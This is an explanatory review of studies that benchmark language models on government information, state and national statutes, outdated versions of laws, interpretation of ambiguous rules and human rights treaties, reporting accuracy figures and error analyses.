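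Most chatbots can now look things up, and Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten models with a search tool. Three experts chose 576 pages from public bodies in Canada, the United States and Australia, split equally among national, state or provincial, and local government. The pages cover public safety, the economy, health and social protection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions with eight options each, one or more of them correct, and had to quote the text on the page that supports each correct option. Two specialists checked all 4,354 questions and kept the 4,097 that both accepted.

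An answer counts only if it selects every correct option and no others. There are 255 possible selections, so guessing earns almost nothing. Each model could run up to three rounds of searches and open ten pages, but it decided for itself whether to search:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Searched, all questions (%) | Searched, national (%) | Searched, local (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.28 | 62.4 | 41.1 | 85.5 |
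| GPT-5.4 | 72.88 | 69.8 | 40.4 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.05 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.44 | 13.5 | 5.0 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.12 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.45 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |

Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.67% on a sample of 150 questions. Models that searched more often were not more accurate than the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for practically every question and came last, while Gemini 3 Flash rarely searched and came fifth. Even so, the ten models scored an average of 10 points higher with the search tool than without it. Giving them the top three results of a single search, with the question as the query, improved their closed-book scores by less than a point, so most of the benefit came from letting the models choose and refine their own searches.

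Accuracy varied more by level of government than by country. It averaged 65.6% on national questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. By country, it averaged 63.4% for the United States, 62.0% for Australia and 59.1% for Canada. Liu and colleagues suspect that training data contains less text from local governments. GPT-5.4 was the exception, scoring 1.9 points higher on local questions than on national ones, perhaps because it ran searches for many more of the local questions.

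On average, 63% to 71% of the links a model cited led to an authoritative government site. For a national question, only national government sites count as authoritative, so a state's page about a national benefit is excluded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, was in the lower group on this measure.

To find out why models failed, the team reran every question a model had answered wrongly, with the source page in the prompt and the search tool switched off. Each model still failed only 2.3% to 4.8% of the questions it had missed. A model that also kept its earlier correct answers would score at least 97% with the page supplied, more than the people scored when they had to find the page themselves. In the first section's terms, *a* is close to 1, and nearly all the difficulty lies in recalling or finding the text.

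Liu and colleagues attribute 72.1% of the failures to retrieval rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge. That total includes 34.5% in which the model answered wrongly from memory without searching. One could equally call those failures gaps in knowledge that a search might have filled.

### A childcare rule, from page to score

One of the failures that remained concerns Australia's Child Care Subsidy. The page, Services Australia's *Who can get it*, explains that a child at secondary school may still qualify if the child needs supervision and is either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with disability. The question asks under what circumstances a child at secondary school can still be eligible. Three of the eight options matter here:

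- B: the child is 13 or under
- C: the child is 14 to 18 and has a disability
- H: the child is 13 to 18 and needs supervision

The correct answers are B and C. GPT-5.4, with the page in its prompt, answered C and H. H is wrong because it would admit a 15-year-old without a disability. The answer scored zero, although the model classified six of the eight options correctly and would have scored 75% with partial credit.

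GPT-5.4's explanation stated the rule correctly, including the need for supervision and both age conditions, but the model then ticked H. This reverses the usual pattern in PubHealthBench, because the model produced a correct statement but failed to recognise one. A parent who read the explanation would have learned the rule, but the tick would have been confusing. The answer key is also slightly imprecise, because B and C both omit the need for supervision. Under the page's wording, a 12-year-old who needs no supervision wouldn't qualify.

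### Recalling a page or advising a person

The childcare question asks for the conditions in the rule and mentions no particular child, so this report counts it as a recall question, or as a reading exercise when the page is in the prompt. An application question from the same page might describe a 15-year-old at secondary school whose parents work until six, and ask whether the parents can get the subsidy for after-school care. The answer is no, but it would be yes if the child had a disability and needed supervision, and the parents could give evidence of this and met the other conditions on care, fees and residence. CIVI's question-writing rules allow such cases but exclude any that need outside knowledge or a second page, as real cases often do.

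Some PubHealthBench questions describe a situation, such as a flu patient whose drug may have stopped working. But the guidance states what to do in exactly that situation, so answering requires recall of the recommendation and little reasoning.

Every question in CitizenQuery-UK comes with a persona, so the dataset looks closest to testing application, although the persona hardly matters in the published examples. In one, a man aged 46 to 65 asks how to book a driving theory test, and the answer would be the same for almost anyone. A sample question in Qwen's prompt tests application better. A teenager aged 15 years and nine months asks about learning to drive a car at 16 with supervision, and the answer depends on the asker's age, whether the road is public and a disability exception. Most of the 22,066 questions are procedural, and it is unclear how many are like this one.

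Cases are harder when the asker leaves out the fact that decides the answer. The Open Data Institute criticises Qwen3-32B for giving a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. This is a fair criticism of the advice, but the benchmark wouldn't reward a model for asking, because it allows only one reply and a question contains no claims for the judge to support.

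The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked the British government's own chatbot 26,000 questions in two pilots. Some phrased their questions in ways it couldn't answer with confidence, so the developers then let it ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, with 90% accuracy. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate answer. Some users also wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal records, which the chatbot can't do.

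## Which law governs: surveys of fifty states and laws that change

A model can state a real rule correctly and still be wrong because the rule belongs to another state or another year. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of French corporate tax. Article 219 of the tax code set the standard rate at 33⅓% in 2018 and has set it at 25% since 2022. A benchmark that covers one jurisdiction's law at one date can't detect this error. On questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 US states, models with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) averaged 66% accuracy, compared with about 58% for always answering no. On Chinese court cases that fall under old statutes, nine recent models scored below 25%, mostly because they applied the newer civil code.

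### Turning a government survey into questions

Each US state has its own unemployment insurance law within a federal framework. The US Department of Labor publishes a comparison of these laws, about 200 pages of tables that take half a dozen lawyers roughly six months to update. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions.

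Most of the tables have a row for each state and a column for each feature of its law. Hariri and Ho wrote one question per column and inserted each state's name in turn. For example, one question was whether people in the state can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

Other tables list only the states that depart from a federal standard. Under federal law, a business generally counts as an employer if it pays $1,500 in wages in a quarter or employs someone in 20 different weeks of a year. Arkansas requires only one employee, and California requires only wages of more than $100. Hariri and Ho used the table of these differences to write a yes-or-no question for every state, asking whether it defines "employer" differently from federal law. The answer is yes only for states in the table, so if the lawyers overlooked a state's provision, LaborBench's answer key has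 a wrong "no" for that state.

### Finding and reading scattered provisions

Hariri and Ho also assembled StateCodes, which contains the statutes of all 50 states and the regulations of 45, about 4 million sections. They used only the parts on unemployment insurance in their experiments. For each question, software retrieved the five passages that looked most relevant and placed the full sections containing them in the prompt.

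Surveying the laws of fifty states is harder than answering a question about one passage. States use different names for the same thing (Florida's unemployment law is called "Reemployment Assistance"), and a section may depend on a definition elsewhere in the code. A "no" is especially hard to establish because it requires searching everywhere a relevant provision could be, whereas finding one provision is enough for a "yes".

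Like CitizenQuery-UK, Hariri and Ho report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds, and is unrelated to recall questions.

The best combination of model and search software, with DeepSeek V3 as the model, reached 69.1%. The five models date from 2024, and three of them were small versions such as GPT-4o mini, so newer models would probably do better. Retrieval raised average F1 from 48% to 67%, mainly because the models found many more of the provisions, which raised recall from 52% to 81%. Precision rose only from 45% to 57% because the models still often answered yes when the state had no such provision. F1 also varied by state, from 52% for Virginia to 81% for Arkansas.

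Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand to see whether errors came from the search or the reading. The right section was among the five retrieved for 93% of the answers, but the models cited it in only 73%. Even when they cited the right section, about a fifth of their answers were wrong. In CIVI, by contrast, models answered nearly every question correctly when the prompt included the right web page. The CIVI models were newer, and a government web page is much easier to read than a statute.

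One error came from Colorado's definition of an employer. Both Colorado and federal law refer to 20 days, with each day in a different calendar week. Google's Gemini incorrectly treated the two thresholds as different, taking Colorado's to be 20 days and the federal one to be 20 weeks. The Department of Labor calls the federal standard the "20 Weeks/$1,500 Rule" in its table, which may have contributed to the mistake.

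### STARA and two commercial tools

Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, built a system for such surveys, the Statutory Research Assistant or STARA. It works in four steps:

1. Software divides a legal code into its smallest numbered units, then combines or splits them into pieces of about 1,000 words.
2. It adds what a reader would need to understand each piece: its place in the code, the definitions of its terms, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and later text that modifies it.
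3. A keyword filter picks out several thousand candidates.
4. A language model reads each candidate and decides whether it meets the researcher's criteria.

For the beehive law from the first section, STARA would include the definition of "school" with the exception for schools. It also reads every candidate instead of only the top five, which gives it a better basis for answering no.

In March 2026, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, compared STARA with the survey tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal research services, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench:

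| System | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hariri and Ho's retrieval systems, average | 66 | 57 | 81 | 67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 | 64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 | 41 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 | 81 |
| STARA, with a corrected answer key | 92 | 94 | 89 | 91 |

The first four rows imply that about 42% of the answers in the original key are "yes". Always answering no would therefore give an accuracy of 58%, the same as Westlaw AI's, and always answering yes would give an F1 of 59%. (Afane and colleagues give the second figure as 67% in their table and 73% in their text. The 67% would be right for the corrected key, where about half the answers are "yes".)

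The two commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, with 596 false positives. When asked whether states may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it answered yes for Alaska and cited, among other provisions, a law on deducting child support. Lexis+ AI had only 97 false positives but missed most of the provisions. On 24 questions, half of its answers changed when Afane and colleagues asked about three states at a time instead of all of them.

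The comparison was not entirely equal. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per query, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the background from some questions. STARA took days to complete the benchmark, while both companies advertise surveys in minutes. The research group behind STARA also offers it only in a closed trial, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### An official answer key with 135 omissions

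Afane and colleagues checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives against the statutes and found that 135 were real provisions that the Department of Labor's survey had left out. Many of the omissions concerned when a state can let people keep benefits that it overpaid. For California, the survey lists only financial hardship as a reason to do this, but the statute also allows it if the person was not at fault and recovery would be unfair, or if the employer induced the overpayment.

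Correcting these entries raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, but the higher figure is probably somewhat too high. Nobody rechecked the questions that both STARA and the survey had answered no, so where both missed a provision, STARA's answer still counts as correct. Some corrections also depended on judgment. For example, Afane and colleagues credited STARA with finding a self-employment program in Minnesota because they considered the state's program equivalent to the kind in the question. Their team also includes some of STARA's developers.

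The commercial tools' scores were not corrected in the same way, but this matters little for the ranking. The 135 questions are about 8% of the total. Even if Westlaw AI had answered yes to all of them, the corrections would raise its accuracy only to about 66%. In a check of three questions across all the states, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right, compared with 7 of STARA's 9.

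The other 46 false positives were real errors. In two, STARA cited the wrong state's law. An appendix to the paper may contain the same mistake, since it labels as Colorado law a passage whose amendment history appears to be Connecticut's. Afane and colleagues classify the remaining 44 as reasoning errors. In one, STARA treated Michigan's power to share information with the food stamp program as a power to deduct food stamp debts.

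STARA also missed 69 provisions that the survey lists. Some used wording that the keyword filter did not catch. Others were not in the statutes, since the survey also covers regulations and official interpretations. A "no" for Utah on whether people may look only for part-time work counts as an error, even though Utah's rule is in regulations or policy documents that STARA did not search.

Many of the reasoning errors involved dates. Michigan's code still contains a formula for weekly benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. STARA quoted that date but still cited the formula as evidence that Michigan uses that method. Afane and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the questions, which don't specify whether expired provisions count. But someone who asks how Michigan calculates benefits presumably wants the current method.

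### What the wrong version costs

Courts often have to apply a rule that is no longer in force. NitiBench+, the Thai benchmark from the first section, has 1,670 cases in 17 areas of law, each labelled with the date of the court's decision. For every section that the court relied on, it includes both the text in force on that date and the text as of 1 September 2026.

In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. Thailand's Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law at the time did not list siblings as heirs. An amendment added them in 2015. A model that applies the current text to this case will wrongly award the sister the money, even though it quotes the law accurately.

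Laws change often. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 51% cite law that has since been amended or repealed. The share is 67% for Supreme Court decisions. Changes in the law can also make a test's answer key outdated, as the 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act may have done to one test on the Act.

To measure the effect, they gave 13 open-weight models the right sections in either the old or the current version. With the current version, scores out of 10 were 0.25 points lower for amended law and 0.79 points lower for repealed law, where there was no current provision to supply. The loss for amended law was 0.45 points in the 428 cases where the amendment changed the relevant rule and zero in the 331 where it changed only the wording, such as replacing "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property equally after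 divorce.

These losses are modest because the wrong text seldom changed the verdict. With the current text, agreement with the court fell by 1.6 percentage points for amended law and 4.5 for repealed law. Most of the loss was in the marks for reasoning, which a test that checks only the verdict would miss.

The software chose the version of the law in this experiment, so NitiBench+ shows how much the wrong version worsens a model's answers but not how often a model would choose it. Three studies, using German, Chinese and French law, do test models on which version of the law they use, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues include them in a list of 53 legal benchmarks and report that none does this.

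### How often models choose the wrong version

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested two kinds of error with German statutes. In the first, the law changed after the model's training data ended. For example, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because a handwritten signature has not been required since 1 January 2025. In the second, the facts are older than the current law. For example, in March 2017 a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking an available judge. That was unlawful at the time but has been allowed since the law changed in August 2017.

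A language model wrote the questions, and legal experts accepted 312 of 697. Another model graded the answers, including whether they applied the right version of the law. The table shows the share that got full marks for this, leaving out questions that involve several provisions:

| Questions and model | From memory (%) | With web search (%) | With retrieval filtered by date (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
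| Law changed after training: ChatGPT-5.1 | 14 | 17 | 73–75 |
| Law changed after training: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5 | 56 | 70–71 |
| Older facts: ChatGPT-5.2 | 35 | 45 | 48–56 |
| Older facts: Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 68–73 |
| Older facts: DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 15 | 47–48 |

When answering from memory, the models failed to get full marks for using the correct version of the law in 65% to 95% of their answers. They relied on the wrong version less often than that, because refusals also count as failures. The prompt told the models to answer only from the legal texts provided, even when it provided none, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of 115 questions. Still, Prior and colleagues found that in most cases the models confidently applied the outdated rule to questions about recent changes. Newer models' training data will include the 2025 amendment, but they will have the same problem with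 laws that change after their training.

Web search was unreliable for older cases. Models using it scored 20 to 24 points higher on the outcome of cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current version of a law.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing the old and new versions of Chinese law from choosing the right one. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply those statutes to many earlier events. The benchmark has 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old statutes and half under the Code. A model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims and must name the provisions that apply. Its score is the number of provisions that it and the court both cite, in the right version, divided by the total number of different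 provisions they cite between them. If the court cites two provisions and the model names both along with two irrelevant ones, it scores 50%.

All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. For each model, between 69% and 94% of errors were citations of the Code in cases governed by an older statute.

Yet the models did well when asked about the law directly. Given a provision and two statutes it might come from, they chose the right statute 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions on when the Code applies to earlier events. Huang and colleagues conclude that missing legal knowledge is probably not the main problem. The evidence is limited, though, because recognising an old provision is easier than recalling it unprompted, and guessing would score 50% on the first test.

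Their next experiment is more convincing. They added a short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the law applies retroactively, without explaining the rules or naming any provision. On old-law cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from about 14% to 47–50%, and GPT-5.4's score at its high reasoning setting rose from 24% to 42%. These models must have learned many of the old provisions but failed to apply them without the reminder. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 2% to 10–13%, so it may not have learned them as well. However, the comparison used only old-law cases, so a reminder that simply pushed models towards older law would have had the same effect, and could make them worse on new-law cases.

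More reasoning did not reliably help. Without the reminder, Qwen3-30B scored 29% with its reasoning mode off and 2% with it on.

The French study suggests that models have little trouble once they receive the right version of a rule. Eleven models answered 209 questions about tax rules as they stood on a stated date. They averaged 3.0% from memory, 2.7% with the current text and 98.3% with retrieval that selected the version for that date. The two low scores are largely due to how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and the current text lacks the right figure for 208 of the 209. The 98.3% is more informative, but the right version was fairly easy to retrieve because the questions gave the date and 84% also named the article.

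In a real dispute, the relevant date may itself be a legal question. Huang and colleagues give the example of a lawsuit decided in 2023 over a guarantee from 2016. A search for the law of 2023 would find the Civil Code, but the older statute generally applies because of the rule against retroactive laws. A search for the law of 2016 could also return the wrong rule, because a newer provision can govern earlier events, for instance when it fills a gap in the old law.

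## Interpreting a rule whose wording is ambiguous

Readers can disagree about what a rule covers even when they have the right version in front of them. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a US insurance case, depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Two studies of how models answer such questions conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. One measured average agreement over many answers and found that models judge whether someone broke a rule much as people do. The other measured stability on single cases and found that models' answers change with the phrasing of the question.

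### People's answers as the answer key

A model that knows the dictionary definition of "landscaping" may still have to decide whether a trampoline is similar enough to a flower bed to count. Disputes over what a word covers are a normal part of law. Lawyers disagree, for instance, about which AI systems are "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. But LegalBench leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers might disagree, and PolicyBench's questions on ideas, interests and institutions are not about what a word covers.

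A rule's wording and its purpose can also point to different answers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) mentions the standard example, a park that bans vehicles. An ambulance is a vehicle, but whoever wrote the ban probably didn't mean to keep ambulances out.

When an ambiguous rule has no agreed answer, researchers compare models with people. This has some basis in American law, where judges often give weight to a text's "ordinary meaning", or how ordinary speakers would understand it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the most useful method would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. In 2024 federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots instead, first about "landscaping" in *Snell* and then about whether threatening someone with a gun leaves them "physically restrained". In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues argue against relying on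 chatbots' replies.

Agreement with ordinary readers is a different standard from legal correctness. A court may have good reasons to read a term differently from most people, and a model that agrees with the court will then score badly on a test of agreement with ordinary readers.

### Dirty boots, new shoes and bare feet

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested how models weigh a rule's text against its purpose. One of their rules bans shoes in a flat, to keep the floor clean. Four visitors cover the possible combinations:

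| | Defeats the purpose | Does not defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the text** | Walks in with dirty boots | Walks in with brand new shoes |
| **Does not break the text** | Walks in barefoot with very dirty feet | Walks in barefoot with clean feet |

The cases of the boots and the clean feet are easy. The cases of the new shoes and the dirty feet show whether a reader gives more weight to the rule's wording or its purpose. These look like application questions, since they give facts and ask whether someone broke the rule, but the hard part is interpreting the rule.

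The other three rules ban dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park and the shooting of wild animals. Each of the four rules has four cases, making 16 in total. In the first experiment, 115 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o did the same, with 240 runs per model.

To test for contamination, Nunes and colleagues gave half the participants and half the model runs cases that were already online. The rest got new cases written after the models' training data ended. In the old set, a blind man brings a guide dog into a restaurant and another customer brings a naughty monkey. The new set replaces them with a man with a service dog and a woman with a squawking parrot.

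Text and purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by every model. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old cases and 2.78 in the new ones, and raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old cases and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones. Nunes and colleagues had expected no difference between the two sets. Because the effect was smaller in the new cases for both people and models, they take this as a sign that the models respond to subtle features of a case as people do.

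This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but weaker evidence of a general ability to interpret rules, because the new cases closely follow the old ones. A model that had learned from published discussions that guide dogs are an exception could easily treat a service dog the same way. The drop among people was also very small, and the models had only one direction of change to match.

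A second experiment used four newer, cheaper models: Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Nunes and colleagues varied the general instructions in four ways and reversed the rating scale in half the runs, so that 1 meant strong agreement. These changes shifted the ratings, but the rule's text and purpose always affected them too, and the text had the larger effect. Across all conditions, the median correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was 0.91, and the correlation was never below 0.775.

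### Four seconds to answer

In an earlier experiment with yes-or-no answers, people relied more on a rule's wording and less on its purpose when they had more time to think. Some participants had to answer within four seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Under time pressure, the share who said that the person had broken the rule rose by 48 percentage points when the person violated the text and by 39 when the person defeated the rule's purpose. After the wait, the increases were 66 and 24 points.

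Nunes and colleagues told models about the same time limits. The models always answered with a single token, so the limits did not change how long they could work. The limits should therefore not affect the answers of a model that understood the task, but a model that had memorised the published results might reproduce the human pattern.

The "pressure" and "wait" conditions made no difference to GPT-4o and Llama. Gemini Pro 1.5 condemned text-only violations, such as the new shoes, more often after a "wait" (70% of its answers) than under "pressure" (54%), as people do. But it treated purpose-only violations, such as the dirty feet, almost the same in both conditions. Claude 3 Opus also became stricter about text-only violations after a "wait", but its answers on purpose-only violations moved in the opposite direction from people's. Of the four newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3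 Flash followed the human pattern, and the other two changed in ways that people don't. Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that this raises concerns about memorisation in the smaller models, though the effects of "pressure" and "wait" varied more with the instructions than the effects of text and purpose did.

The last experiment actually varied how long five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could think by setting their reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Three showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the text at higher effort, whereas people rely on it more after a forced wait. With only 60 runs per setting, the experiment could have missed small effects in the other models.

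### Nine ways to ask about a trampoline

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked whether a model gives the same answer when only the form of the question changes. They illustrate the method with a case modelled on *Snell*. John's insurance covers claims that arise from his "landscaping" work. He installs a trampoline for a family, their daughter is later injured on it, and they successfully sue him. The model has to consider how ordinary speakers of English would understand "landscaping" and decide whether John is covered. The question takes nine forms:

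| Question, in short | A "yes" or "A" means |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Covered |
| Is John not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Covered |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Covered |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | Covered |
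| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | Not covered |

The team asked 15 models all nine forms of the question about each of 138 insurance scenarios. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" (or to the two options) as the first word of each answer. Fourteen were open models, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, and the other was the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

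Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict in all nine forms. Coin-flipping would give about the same number, but the models weren't answering at random. Some mostly repeated one answer. As the table shows, a model that always chose "yes" or "A" would find John covered in five forms and not covered in four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama came close. It answered "covered" to all 138 plain yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts split five to four on 129 of the scenarios. Such a model is not interpreting the policy, so its instability shows little about interpretation.

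GPT-4's verdicts were much more consistent. At least seven of the nine agreed in 125 of the 138 scenarios, although all nine agreed in only five. The "disagree" and "not" forms caused many of the changes across the models. Without the four forms that most often produced the minority verdict, GPT-4's verdicts were unanimous in 92 scenarios, or 67%. In the other third, the verdict still depended on fairly simple changes, such as reversing "yes or no".

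The study can't show whether people would be more consistent, because the human participants answered only one form of the question. Some of the other forms are confusing. For example, answering "no" to "Is John not covered?" could mean either that he is covered or that he isn't.

Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with people using an earlier survey of more than 1,300 Americans, with about 30 answers per scenario. GPT-4 did best, with an *R*² of 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question, meaning that a straight line based on its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought each claim was covered. Its *R*² was between 0.54 and 0.60 for six of the nine forms of the question and no higher than 0.24 for the other three.

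GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is slightly inflated because the team used the human answers to choose the cut-off between the two verdicts. But some of the majorities are uncertain. If the public is split 55 to 45 on a scenario, a sample of 30 people will favor the minority view nearly a quarter of the time.

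One of GPT-4's apparent errors concerns Belinda, a sculptor who fills her bath with paint. The bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers "escape of water", which it defines as damage from a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. However, GPT-4 and the survey respondents were answering different questions. GPT-4 had to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bath is plainly inside the house. Respondents judged whether the policy covered the claim, so they could answer no because paint isn't water.

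### Average agreement and stability on one case

The two studies report agreement in different units, but GPT-4's best result on the insurance scenarios, an *R*² of 0.60, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. That is about equal to the lowest correlation in the second experiment by Nunes and colleagues. It is also close to the median of 0.78 in their time-pressure test of the same four newer models, where correlations with people ranged from 0.56 to 0.94. Half the cases in both experiments were easy, like the dirty boots and the clean feet, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

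A high correlation can even coexist with wrong verdicts on every hard case. Suppose people's average ratings for the four visitors are as follows, and a change of wording leads a model to swap the two in the middle:

| Visitor | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| New shoes | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Dirty bare feet | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Clean bare feet | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With 4 as the midpoint, the model's ratings now treat the new shoes as allowed and the dirty feet as a violation, the opposite of people's ratings. The correlation is still 0.92. These numbers are invented, and the newer models that Nunes and colleagues tested did give more weight to the text than to the purpose, as people do. But their correlations don't show how often the verdict on a single case would change, which matters more than the average to someone asking about one insurance claim.

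The models differed too. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, apart from GPT-4, because Judge Newsom had argued that chatbots learn ordinary usage from their enormous training data. Their results count against that argument but are weaker evidence about current chatbots. The researchers also report on a follow-up in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in phrasing but still didn't agree closely with people. Stability therefore seems to have improved more than agreement with people.

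Defenders of using models can answer that a model's errors matter less if human judges make as many. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez used questions from real cases and found that models predicted how ordinary readers would understand a text about as well as the judges in those cases had. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority.

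Critics can reply that a court has to give reasons and that a litigant can't keep rephrasing the question until the judge changes her mind. With an unstable model, each side can try different prompts and submit the answer it likes. A more stable model would make this harder, but it could still be consistently wrong about what people think. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) add in *Generative Misinterpretation* that a persuasive answer doesn't prove principled reasoning. They also doubt that any experiment could settle whether a model interprets correctly, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

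*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) partly avoids this problem by removing a negotiated term from real contracts and asking readers to predict it, so their answers can be checked against the original wording. Models were right 88% of the time, experienced lawyers 59%, and laypeople about half the time, which was twice the chance level. The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual. The method tests whether a reader can infer an unstated term from the rest of a deal, but it can't establish what an ambiguous word like "landscaping" means, because there is no hidden wording to check against.

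Even a model that always matched the majority wouldn't show how divided people are. In the first experiment by Nunes and colleagues, people's ratings of the same case had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, while the models' ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, even after the team had adjusted the randomness of the models' answers to match people's as closely as possible. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take. The models' answers were mostly within the range of people's but again more uniform, and some models treated a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to be closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. For an ambiguous rule, a better answer key would record the share of people who chose each reading,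 so that a model could lose marks for being certain where people are divided.

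## Treaties and human rights law

Many treaty provisions are vaguer than the terms of an insurance policy, and often no single court can settle what they mean, so it is hard to write questions with an agreed answer. In a small pilot on the right to water, three leading models chose the right rule 72% to 77% of the time, but correctly chose the obligation that the state had broken only 47% to 54% of the time. A much larger collection of Swiss law exams includes international law, but only 11 of its 2,541 open test questions come from a course on human rights.

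### Why treaties are harder to test than statutes

Article 11 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), a 1966 UN treaty, recognises a right to an adequate standard of living, including food, clothing and housing. It does not mention water. In General Comment No. 15, published in 2002, the UN committee that monitors the treaty took the view that the right also covers water, because the word "including" means that the list is not exhaustive. Such comments are not binding, but lawyers rely on them. A model that recalled only the treaty's text could easily miss the right to water.

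Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, who ran the pilot, describe two further difficulties in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026). International human rights law has no single highest court, so its meaning depends on UN committees, independent experts, and regional and national courts. States also have to realise economic and social rights progressively, as far as their resources allow. The same dry standpipes could therefore put a rich country in breach but not a poor one, and an answer key based on one country's approach would be wrong for another.

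A tester also has to know whether a state has joined the treaty, and on what terms. The United States has signed the ICESCR but not ratified it. In 1992 it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes a provision's effect for one state. The reservation let it keep the death penalty for crimes committed by people under 18, which Article 6 of that covenant forbids. Testers rarely need such information for questions about a statute, because a statute normally binds everyone in the territory it covers.

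Some treaties have a court whose rulings can be used to check a model's answers. Thais and colleagues describe a 2016 study that used simple classifiers to predict, from the facts of a case, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The predictions were right 79% of the time. But the facts came from the judgments, which the court writes once it knows the outcome, so they may hint at the result.

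Where there is no judgment to consult, people's answers can again serve as the key. For *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), two of the authors classified 150 chatbot answers by whether they violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A model judge agreed with the final human labels in about 91% of cases, and most of its errors were in cases where human annotators had also disagreed. (The 91% would be less impressive if most of the answers violated nothing.)

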